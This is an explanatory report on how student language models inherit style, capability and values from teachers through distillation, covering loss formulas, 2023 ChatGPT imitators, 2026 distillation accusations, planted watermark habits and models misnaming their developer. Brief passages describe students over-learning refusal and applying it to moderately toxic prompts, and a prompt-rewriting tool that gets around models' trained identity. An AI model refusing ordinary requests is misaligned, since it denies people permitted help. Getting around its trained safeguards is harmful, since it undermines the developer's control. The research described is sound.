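# What Language Models Inherit from the Models They Imitate: Style, Capability and Values

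## How one language model is trained on another's outputs

Distillation trains one language model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to save money. A large model that is expensive to run writes answers to thousands of problems, and a small model trains on those answers until it can do much of the same work more cheaply. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons. A developer can draw on a closed model, whose owner sells access but keeps the model itself private, by collecting what it writes. A system can also improve by learning from its own earlier successes. When the developer has only the teacher's text, researchers often call the practice imitation.

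Developers want a student model to learn its teacher's skills, but the teacher's text also has a tone, pet phrases, political opinions, refusals of certain requests and occasional odd faults. Experiments are needed to determine how much of this the student picks up, and how.

### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the probabilities fit a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not yet act as an assistant and may well follow a question with more questions.

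Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on a much smaller set of example answers, written by people or by another model. Afterwards the model answers questions more or less in the manner of the examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so it needs no examples to copy. A grader scores the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that checks the result, or another model. If it is another model, that teacher can shape the student without writing any of the text the student trains on.

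### Hard, soft and on-policy distillation

Hard distillation is SFT on text sampled from the teacher. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual recipe for reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. The teacher works through problems with known solutions, the developer discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer, and the student trains on the rest. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's text $y$ of $n$ tokens, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

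$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim P_T(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. Lowering the loss means raising the student's probability for each token that the teacher happened to write.

Soft distillation, also called logit distillation, uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token $v$:

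$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v} P_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log P_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

*What Is AI Model Distillation?* (Wright, 2026) gives the example of a picture that a teacher model labels 85% motorcycle, 12% e-bike and 2.7% donkey. From these percentages, the student model can learn that motorcycles look more like e-bikes than like donkeys, which it couldn't learn from the label "motorcycle" alone.

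In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities serve to score it. A common form of the loss is

$$L_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \frac{P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Training penalizes the student wherever it writes something to which it assigns a higher probability than the teacher does. Because the student generates the text itself, including any false starts, the corrections apply to situations it actually encounters.

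In an invented example, a user asks for help with a letter, and the models have a vocabulary of three words. The teacher's probabilities for the first word of the reply are 70, 20 and 10%, and the student starts with rather different probabilities. The table compares how one training step pushes the student's score for each word under the hard and soft methods. The push equals the target probability minus the student's current probability.

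| First word | Teacher | Student before training | Push, hard (teacher wrote "Certainly") | Push, soft | On-policy penalty if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly | 70% | 20% | +0.8 | +0.5 | −1.25 |
| Sure | 20% | 30% | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.41 |
| Yes | 10% | 50% | −0.5 | −0.4 | +1.61 |

Under hard distillation the student sees only the word the teacher wrote, not the teacher's probabilities, such as the 20% and the 10%. One reply in ten opens with "Yes", and that reply pushes the student further towards a word it already overuses. These errors cancel over many draws because the average hard push exactly equals the soft push, so both methods train the student towards the same result, though hard distillation can take a lot of text to get there. In ten replies to this prompt, there is a 35% chance that "Yes" never turns up. Later in a reply, the same preceding words hardly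 ever recur, so the student usually gets only one draw at each position. The average hard push no longer equals the soft push if the developer filters the replies or makes the teacher always write its most probable word. In the latter case, the student's target becomes "Certainly" at 100%.

Soft distillation gives the student all three of the teacher's probabilities at once. On-policy distillation, in the simple form above, gives it only the teacher's probability for the word the student chose. Here the student most often chooses "Yes", which has a penalty of log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. Training moves probability from words with high penalties to words with low ones.

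Developers often have no choice of method. Kajitsuka and colleagues explain that hard distillation is the main way to train students on reasoning traces because providers of closed models often withhold the models' probabilities, and because different model families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities cannot be matched directly.

The relation between teacher and student matters a great deal for subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait. In a same-base pair, both models were trained from one base model, so they began with identical weights. A cross-family pair has different base models, as when Kajitsuka and colleagues used Google's Gemma-2 models to teach Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Two sizes of Qwen2.5 fall in between, since they have the same developer but separate weights.

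### Telling style, capability and values apart

Researchers measure style mainly with preference ratings and text classifiers. In a preference rating, a person or a model reads two answers and picks the better one. These ratings capture tone and layout, but they are an imprecise measure of style because raters who cannot check the facts tend to prefer answers that sound right. The 2023 imitators of ChatGPT did well with raters roughly for this reason. A text classifier, which is trained to identify which model wrote a passage from the text alone, measures style more precisely. If it regularly mistakes the student's writing for the teacher's, the student has picked up the teacher's style.

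Measuring capability requires tasks that can be scored, such as mathematics problems with one right answer or programs that must pass a set of tests. Style has little effect on these scores, but a model gets no points, even on a problem it can solve, if it refuses to answer or uses a format the marking program cannot read.

The strongest evidence about a model's values comes from testing how it behaves. Researchers put the model in a situation where it must choose between two actions, such as reporting its own mistake or hiding it, and count how often it chooses each across many runs and wordings. Asking a model for its opinions is easier and also common, but a model can give the approved answer to a question about honesty and still hide its mistake.

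In this report, a trait is any measurable tendency other than skill at tasks, including verbal habits, opinions and refusals.

### Control students and the transfer ratio

A student model that shows a trait after distillation may not have learned it from the teacher. The student may have had the trait since pretraining, the training prompts may encourage it, or fine-tuning of any kind may bring it out.

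Testing students only after distillation can hide whether it improved their capability. Earlier studies did this to find the best teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues reran some of this work with Qwen2.5 students of 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and also scored each student before training. On five mathematics benchmarks, most students scored lower after distillation than before. On one benchmark, the drop was smaller in runs with fewer weight updates, so fine-tuning itself may have done some of the harm, regardless of what the teacher wrote, but the researchers leave the cause open. Distillation usually helped on a different set of tasks, which they chose because the teachers were far better at them than the students.

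Comparing a student before and after training can show that it changed, but not that the teacher caused the change. To show that, an experiment needs a control student, which is a second copy of the same starting model, trained with the same prompts, number of examples and settings but on the outputs of a teacher that lacks the trait. Matching the number of examples is important. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that stronger teachers produced better students mainly because they supplied more correct answers to train on, and less because their reasoning was better.

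With a control student in hand, one can say how much of a trait came across. Let $T$ be the rate of the trait in the teacher and $T_0$ its rate in a plain teacher without the trait. Let $S$ be the rate in the student and $S_0$ the rate in the control student. The transfer ratio is

$$R = \frac{S - S_0}{T - T_0}$$

In a hypothetical example, a trait appears in 60% of the teacher's answers and 10% of a plain teacher's, and in 30% of the student's answers and 10% of the control student's. The students differ by 20 points and the teachers by 50, so the ratio is 20/50, or 0.4. A ratio of 0 means none of the difference passed to the student, 1 means all of it did, and a negative ratio means the student moved away from its teacher.

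If the control student had shown the trait in 25% of its answers, the student's 30% would look just as striking, but the ratio would drop to 0.1 because most of the rise would have happened with either teacher.

The ratio's standard error is about 0.04 with 1,000 answers from each of the four models in the first example. With 100 answers each, it is about 0.12, and the data would fit any ratio from roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Neither figure accounts for variation between training runs. If the two teachers barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little. Researchers who build a trait into a teacher can compare it with the original model, but outsiders studying a commercial teacher such as Claude or GPT have no copy without the trait. They have to substitute another model, and the result depends on which one they choose.

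### How common the practice is in late 2026

Outsiders cannot tell how much of any company's training text came from a rival's model, but accusations made in 2026 give some idea of the scale. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation on 8 September in a joint notice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, through channels that hid who was asking and broke the American companies' terms of use.

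Two days later Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its own count in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed over 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026, and over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months. Over shorter periods, it attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek (14 days), 3.4 million to Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI (17 days), and 400,000 to Xiaomi (20 days). Anthropic's list of seven companies also includes MiniMax and SenseTime, but not StepFun. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) had reported nearly 29 million exchanges for Alibaba from April onwards, so the periods of the two Alibaba counts overlap.

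Anthropic describes mostly hard distillation between model families. Alibaba's requests carried a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning as ordinary text before the answer, and Alibaba then turned the transcripts into SFT data for its Qwen models. Xiaomi and Zhipu also had Claude grade answers, and SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. Anthropic also says that models copied this way lack Claude's safeguards. These claims come from a competitor, and not every exchange with Claude is a training example, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected.

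The companies have said little. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the agencies' notice, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), and Alibaba did not immediately respond about Anthropic's count, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The Chinese government did respond. Its foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations or smears". Its commerce ministry said that the charges are groundless and that distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The commerce ministry had already made both points when Moonshot faced accusations over its Kimi K3 model, as shown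 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The US agencies and Anthropic also call distillation itself legitimate.

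## The 2023 experiments on imitating ChatGPT

Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models, in February 2023, and within about a week someone leaked the weights. University groups began training LLaMA on text from OpenAI's models. Several soon reported chatbots that had cost a few hundred dollars to train and seemed nearly as good as OpenAI's. In May, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, which had built one of these chatbots, reported that such models learned ChatGPT's style but very little of its ability.

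### Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

Stanford researchers announced Alpaca on 13 March. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions with human-written answers and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 series, generate more like them. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (weights) on these examples cost less than $100. Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model wrote which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The researchers warned that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974.

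LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, announced Vicuna on 30 March 2023 and claimed that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. They added a note to the figure saying that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific". They had fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, for about $300, on some 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people post their ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4 then marked each model's answers to 80 questions, each out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638 points, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The marking scale was generous, since LLaMA-13B without fine-tuning got 513 points when GPT-4 compared it with Vicuna, about three quarters of ChatGPT's total. LMSYS also noted that Vicuna was bad at mathematics and that GPT-4 was not very good at marking mathematical answers.

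In April, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley released Koala and asked about 100 crowd workers to compare its answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which. The workers rated Koala's answers as equal or better in over half of the cases. The team suggested that well-chosen training data might improve small models more than extra size would. But they also saw Koala confidently state falsehoods, and wondered whether small models inherit a large model's confident style before its accuracy.

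Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published a leaked memo by a Google researcher who called the best of these models "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and expected free models to overtake Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo.

### What the Berkeley team did

Much of the Koala team returned to the question a few weeks later in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a series of ChatGPT imitators and tested them with benchmarks as well as ratings. A revised version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with added tests of mathematics and summarization.

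The students were GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. Their training text came from three public sources:

- about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, after the team removed duplicates and text in other languages than English
- about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a research collection that pairs them with human answers
- 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord, a chat platform

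The team trained students on subsets of this mixture, from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The method was hard distillation, with no step that selected for correct answers. The team also sorted a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests by hand. About a third asked for a piece of writing, about a sixth were general questions, and another sixth or so were coding tasks.

Seventy-one crowd workers compared pairs of unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitator, to 255 new prompts. They chose the better answer or called the two equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The best imitator's answers were rated equal to or better than ChatGPT's about 70% of the time.

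In that figure, Gudibande and colleagues count ties together with the imitator's wins. ChatGPT won the other 30%, so if the workers rated more than 40% of the pairs equal, ChatGPT won more often than the imitator. Even on a cautious reading, the workers saw the two models as close.

### Ratings against benchmarks

The benchmark results were very different. The team used MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions), HumanEval (small programming tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On all of them, the 13-billion-parameter student's scores stayed flat or fell as the team trained it on more ChatGPT text, and they remained far below ChatGPT's.

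The table shows how far imitation moved LLaMA towards ChatGPT, in style and on two tasks. The last column divides the student's change by the original gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. This resembles the transfer ratio, but it compares the student with the base model because the team trained no control student. For the style measures, the ChatGPT column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, because even those don't match perfectly.

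| Measure | LLaMA | Imitator | ChatGPT | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Trivia score (13B student) | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
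| News summary score (13B student) | 27.3 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 27% |

The imitator needed very little data to learn the tone. After 20 million tokens, GPT-4 already rated 99% of the imitator's answers as authoritative. Imitating lists took more data, with the rate rising from 50% at 20 million tokens to 81% at 150 million.

An answer about reinforcement learning shows how an imitation can be fluent but wrong. The question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes actions more likely when a high total reward follows them. Total reward varies a lot from one attempt to the next, so REINFORCE learns noisily. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, so that training can compare each action's result with that estimate. ChatGPT explained this more or less correctly in an opening paragraph, a list and a closing summary.

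The imitator's answer had the same three parts and the same assured tone. But its list described standard REINFORCE as having a separate critic for every action, when it has no critic. The list also described REINFORCE as learning "the policy and actor separately", but the actor is the policy, the part that chooses actions. Anyone who knows the subject would see these mistakes at once, but a crowd worker would have to look them up, and the instructions asked only for a judgement of overall subjective quality.

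In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether tone misleads raters. They had several models answer prompts either assertively or cautiously, asked crowd workers to mark the errors, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. The workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Other workers' ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). In a separate experiment, refusing to answer lowered the rating far more than a factual error did.

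The finding fits the Berkeley team's results, although it involved different raters and models. The imitators stayed on task, which the base models often failed to do, and their answers sounded confident. Both traits would have earned them good ratings whether or not they had more knowledge than the base models.

GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', although GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT slightly more. This agreement adds little evidence. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on a dozen datasets and found that GPT-4's preference for a student correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in its answers. They doubted that GPT-4 was judging by token count alone, but a judge that favours long, varied answers will tend to rate ChatGPT's imitators highly.

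### Imitating one task or everything

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish broad imitation, which covers everything the teacher does, from imitation of a single task. To test single-task imitation, they showed ChatGPT five trivia questions with answers, drawn at random from a set of ten, and asked for similar ones. They repeated this until they had 6,000 more. The original ten included questions about the name of the bird in *The Lion King* and the year the first Harry Potter film came out.

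Training on these 6,000 questions raised the 13-billion-parameter student's trivia score from 20 to 27, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT's 31. Training on the much larger mixture of chat had lowered the score from 20 to 15. The 7-billion-parameter student started at 17 and scored 22 after training on the trivia questions and 10 after training on the chat.

The students probably learned how to format a trivia answer, as a name or a date and nothing else, rather than facts from ChatGPT, because 6,000 questions can hardly have covered many of the answers in the test. The benchmark only gives credit for an exact match, so a student with a chatty style can lose points even when its answer is correct. The Berkeley team blames the falling scores on a mismatch between conversational training text and the benchmarks. This problem affects MMLU less, because the team scored it by which answer letter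 the model gave the highest probability, and the MMLU scores still did not rise.

The contrast between task-specific and broad imitation was weaker for summarization. The team trained students on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages, then tested them on news articles and scored their summaries by word overlap with a reference summary. The 13-billion-parameter student's score rose from 27.3 to 33.6, about twice the gain it made from broad imitation. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 22.1 to 29.2 with the summaries and to 28.7 with general chat, although only about 4% of the ShareGPT requests in the team's sample were for summaries. Broad imitation therefore improved at least one task score, though a suitable style also raises word overlap.

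A better base model helped much more than additional ChatGPT text. Both ratings and benchmark scores rose steadily with the size of the student. The imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. The team argues that a model gets its knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning on so little data mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. On this view, training a student on facts it doesn't know may do harm by teaching it to guess.

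The evidence on size comes from only three students, and the smallest belonged to an older family with different pretraining, so size was not the only difference. Wang and colleagues provided better evidence by training four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of human and GPT-written examples. The students' average scores ranged from 22.2 for OPT, which was pretrained on 180 billion tokens, to 45.7 for LLaMA-2, which was pretrained on 2 trillion.

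According to *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), the standard form of on-policy distillation also passes on facts only weakly, though it passes on multi-step skills strongly. A loss of the kind used in soft distillation passed on facts much better. The choice of loss probably doesn't explain the 2023 result, since hard distillation on average pushes the student in the same direction as soft distillation.

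### Toxic language

Gudibande and colleagues also measured toxicity, a trait related to values. They gave the models RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model into abusive language, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity classifier. The imitators wrote significantly less toxic text than LLaMA, and the more ChatGPT text they had trained on, the less toxic they became. The team concluded that the imitators had inherited ChatGPT's habit of abstaining. They saw this as a real use for imitation, because a developer with a strong base model could copy a rival's safety behaviour without paying people to write examples of it.

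Without a control student, it is hard to say how much of this came from ChatGPT in particular. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test, with prompts that try to draw out hateful statements about various groups. LLaMA-13B produced toxic text 82.6% of the time. After training on ShareGPT, it did so only 2.5% of the time, well below ChatGPT's own 27.7%, so a trait can be stronger in the student than in the teacher. Wang and colleagues suspect that the students learned refusal too well and applied it to anything moderately toxic.

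Training the same model on Open Assistant, a set of conversations written by people, lowered the figure to 5.2%, so a ChatGPT-like teacher was not necessary. Dolly, another human-written set, left it at 78.9%. With LLaMA-7B, ShareGPT had a clearer advantage (5.5%, against 39.2% for Open Assistant). ChatGPT's text was thus an unusually reliable way to make a student less toxic, but suitable human text might also have produced some of the drop that Gudibande and colleagues measured. Neither test measured how the students would answer a moral or political question.

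### Did the imitators really gain nothing?

Other groups found larger gains in capability from much the same data. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT, which raised its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3, its GSM8K score from 14.5 to 27.0 and its HumanEval score from 28.6 to 34.1. Its score on questions in 11 languages fell from 43.2 to 30.5. They cite the Berkeley paper but disagree with its interpretation, arguing that imitation can improve a student significantly if the data covers a wide enough range of skills.

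The Vicuna team published similar results in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), including a comparison of LLaMA-7B models trained on different amounts of ShareGPT data.

| Training text | MMLU | GPT-4's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| 4.8 million tokens (3,000 selected conversations) | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| 184 million tokens | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| 370 million tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |

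Training on three thousand conversations produced nearly all the improvement in ratings. The MMLU score had barely moved by then, but it kept rising as the data grew. GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, scored 70.0 on MMLU and 7.94 in the ratings, so the student trained on the most data closed about a third of the gap in MMLU and nearly two thirds of the gap in ratings. Imitation still transferred style faster and more completely than capability, but the Berkeley team's claim that it closes "little to none" of the capability gap looks too strong.

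It is unclear why the groups disagree. The amount of data is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the Vicuna team's student had gained almost nine points after 184 million tokens, not far above the Berkeley team's maximum of 150 million. Prompting also matters, because giving no worked examples, as Wang and colleagues did on MMLU, leaves a base model more to gain from learning the format. But the Vicuna team gave five examples, as the Berkeley team did, and its student still improved.

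The gain may not have come entirely from the teacher. Flan V2, built from existing research datasets and human-written instructions, raised LLaMA-13B's MMLU score to 50.6, slightly above the ShareGPT student's. The evidence that ChatGPT contributed is stronger in mathematics, where training on ShareGPT raised the score to 27.0, compared with 18.0 for Dolly and 15.0 for Open Assistant, both written by people. However, these datasets contain different prompts, so the comparison is not properly controlled. Training on worked solutions written by people produced a higher score than any of the three, 40.0.

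### From the preprint to the conference paper

In the May 2023 preprint version of their paper, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that "model imitation is a false promise" and that only an unwieldy amount of imitation data or a more capable base model could close the gap between open and closed models.

The conclusion of the 2024 abstract first says that imitation can be useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, then that it falls short of its full promise in many ways. Elsewhere, the wording about what broad imitation needs changed from "would require" to "may require". Both versions advise people who want better open models to work on base models instead of copying ChatGPT. The new abstract is firmer on one point. It says that adding more imitation data cannot by itself close the gap, whereas the preprint said that an enormous amount might. The body of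 the paper still leaves that possibility open.

The experiments do not settle whether imitation can improve a model's capabilities. The largest student had 13 billion parameters, and the largest dataset was 150 million tokens of material that ChatGPT users had chosen to post. Scores do not stay flat for every larger model, since a 65-billion-parameter student that Wang and colleagues trained on ShareGPT gained nine points in both mathematics and programming. The Berkeley data also contained no reasoning traces checked for correct answers, a kind of training text that later proved far more effective. The experiments used ChatGPT only to write examples, and Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that using it to grade a student's own answers, or choosing the prompts more cleverly, might have worked better.

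## Tone, phrasing and self-identification

The Berkeley team judged how well its imitators copied ChatGPT's manner by a few features chosen in advance, such as lists and an authoritative tone. A text classifier can use any pattern in the text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one to identify which of five models had written an answer: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9% when the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, and 73.1% when they blanked out the words and kept only the layout. With only the first token, accuracy was about 50%.

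Students pick up these habits from their training text. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama base model and a Gemma base model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told those two students apart 98.9% of the time. The training text had more influence than the base model on how a student wrote, but neither result measures how closely a student matched its teacher.

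### A habit of asking back

In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) measured how closely student models matched their teacher in a habit the researchers had planted. They wanted to help companies detect unauthorized copying by giving a model an unusual habit and then checking suspected students for it. A hidden instruction made the teacher, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, end its answers with a clarifying question about the user's purpose or circumstances.

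The researchers trained three small base models from other families on 3,009 of these answers. The students were Google's Gemma and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Alibaba's Qwen, with 0.8 billion. The researchers also trained control students on the teacher's ordinary answers to the same prompts. The students then answered 561 new prompts without the hidden instruction, and another model judged whether each answer showed the habit.

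In two milder versions, the habit appeared in only about a fifth of the training answers. One kept the clarifying question, and the other replaced it with a statement tying the advice to the user's goal, such as one beginning "If you're aiming for". The student figures below are averages over three training runs.

| Training text | Teacher | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers (rate of clarifying questions) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
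| Question in every answer | 90.9% | 80.9% | 73.6% | 41.1% |
| Question in a fifth of answers | 17.9% | 15.5% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| Statement in a fifth of answers | about 17% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |

For the strong version, Yang and colleagues divide each student's rate by the teacher's, which gives 88.9% for Gemma, 80.9% for OLMo and 45.2% for Qwen. The transfer ratio, which also involves subtracting the rates in the ordinary answers, is about 0.89 for Gemma, 0.80 for OLMo and 0.43 for Qwen. These figures are approximate because the teacher's rate comes from the training prompts and the students' rates come from new ones.

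The rates in the last two rows are much lower mostly because the teacher seldom showed the habit. The rarer question appeared in Gemma's and Qwen's answers nearly as often as in the teacher's, and in OLMo's almost twice as often. The statement transferred less well than the question, even though both appeared in answers to the same prompts. The judging model was also less reliable at spotting statements.

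Yang and colleagues offer three possible reasons why Qwen lagged behind in the strong version, but they did not test them. Its pretraining may have given it assistant-like habits that competed with the new one, it is slightly smaller, and it splits the wording of the questions into different tokens. Size looks like the weakest reason, because the same Qwen base model learned the habit from a larger Qwen teacher in an earlier trial, ending 99.6% of its answers with a question mark, against 5.1% for a control student. That trial used a cruder measure and a single training run, but it shows that a model of 0.8 billion parameters can learn the habit. The three reasons also don't readily explain why Qwen kept up with Gemma when the question was rare.

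The researchers also argue that students learned a general tendency to relate answers to the user's situation, rather than just specific wording, because they picked up both the question and the statement, which share no wording. The experiment does not establish this, because each student was tested for the form it had trained on, and imitating the wording would produce the same result. Testing whether students trained on the questions also produce the statements would distinguish the two explanations.

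### Models that give another company's name

Some models name another company's model when a user asks who they are. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected early cases in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*. When asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro answered that it was Baidu's model Wenxin. Spark, made by the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to confirm that it came from OpenAI. When Li and colleagues tested 27 models, seven misidentified themselves, though Spark no longer did.

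The problem continued in later models. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer in their answers, most often OpenAI. A model from the Allen Institute for AI named OpenAI, and one from Mistral named Anthropic.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 recent models about their identity indirectly, because most models answer correctly when asked directly. They hid the question in stories, puzzles and pictures, and followed up evasive answers. MiniMax-M2.5 plainly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano, Grok-4.1-fast and Llama-3.3-70B almost never did. The wrong answers mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Another model did all the scoring, and a spot check found that it did not consistently separate plain claims from hedged or role-played ones.

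Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to estimate how heavily developers had distilled other models from what their models said about their own identity. They used a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get around a model's trained identity, and counted the answers that contradicted the facts. GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most of these answers, and Claude and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none. They also had a model rate how similar each model's answers were to GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-70B scored 3.63. Qwen-Max scored 4.17, close to the 4.24 for an older version of GPT-4o.

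A stricter count by Lee and colleagues suggests that many of the wrong names came from leading prompts. When they excluded prompts containing identity-related words and required such words in the answer, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

Lee and colleagues' comparison of base models with the assistants built from them is even harder to interpret as an estimate of distillation. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.211 and the assistant version 0.000, and they conclude that base models show a higher degree of distillation. But an assistant has been through all of its base model's training and more, so it cannot have learned from less of another model's text. The assistant version scored lower because fine-tuning had taught it what to answer.

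### Why a wrong name is weak evidence

A base model has no special knowledge of its origin. When chatbots in its training text are asked what they are and who made them, the usual answer is likely to be ChatGPT and OpenAI, because people have posted so many ChatGPT conversations online. The model will tend to give the same answer unless its developer teaches it another. A model can therefore call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never sent OpenAI a prompt.

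In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek attributes OpenAI's influence on its base model to web pages it collected, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's output in the final phase of pretraining. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek also told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. DeepSeek has an interest in saying so and has not published its training data. A model's use of the wrong name for itself cannot settle the matter, since both accidental exposure through web pages and deliberate copying would produce that error.

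Even companies with strong models of their own have had this problem. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lacked a clear sense of which model they were. Each was more easily confused about whether it was Claude than about whether it was the other model. Four newer models that reason before answering nearly always gave the right family name. They may have reasoned their way to the answer, or their developers may have trained them better.

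Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of models deliberately trained on a rival's answers give a wrong name, and that 40% of other models do too. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a company had copied its rival should raise that only to 60% after seeing its model give a wrong name.

A model that names itself correctly may still have learned from another company's model, because its developer can replace "Claude" with its own model's name throughout the training text or add examples of the right answer. Krishna and Jain found that the share of conversations in which models misidentified themselves fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Moonshot's Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. They suspect the cause is better identity training. The drop isn't evidence that the newer models learned less from other companies' text.

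Li and colleagues went too far when they attributed models' mistakes about their own identity to hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible falsehood. They had found that the models making these mistakes differed greatly in their patterns of words and grammar. Those differences make it unlikely that one model was simply another renamed, but they don't rule out distillation, because a model trained partly on ChatGPT's text can still write differently from ChatGPT.

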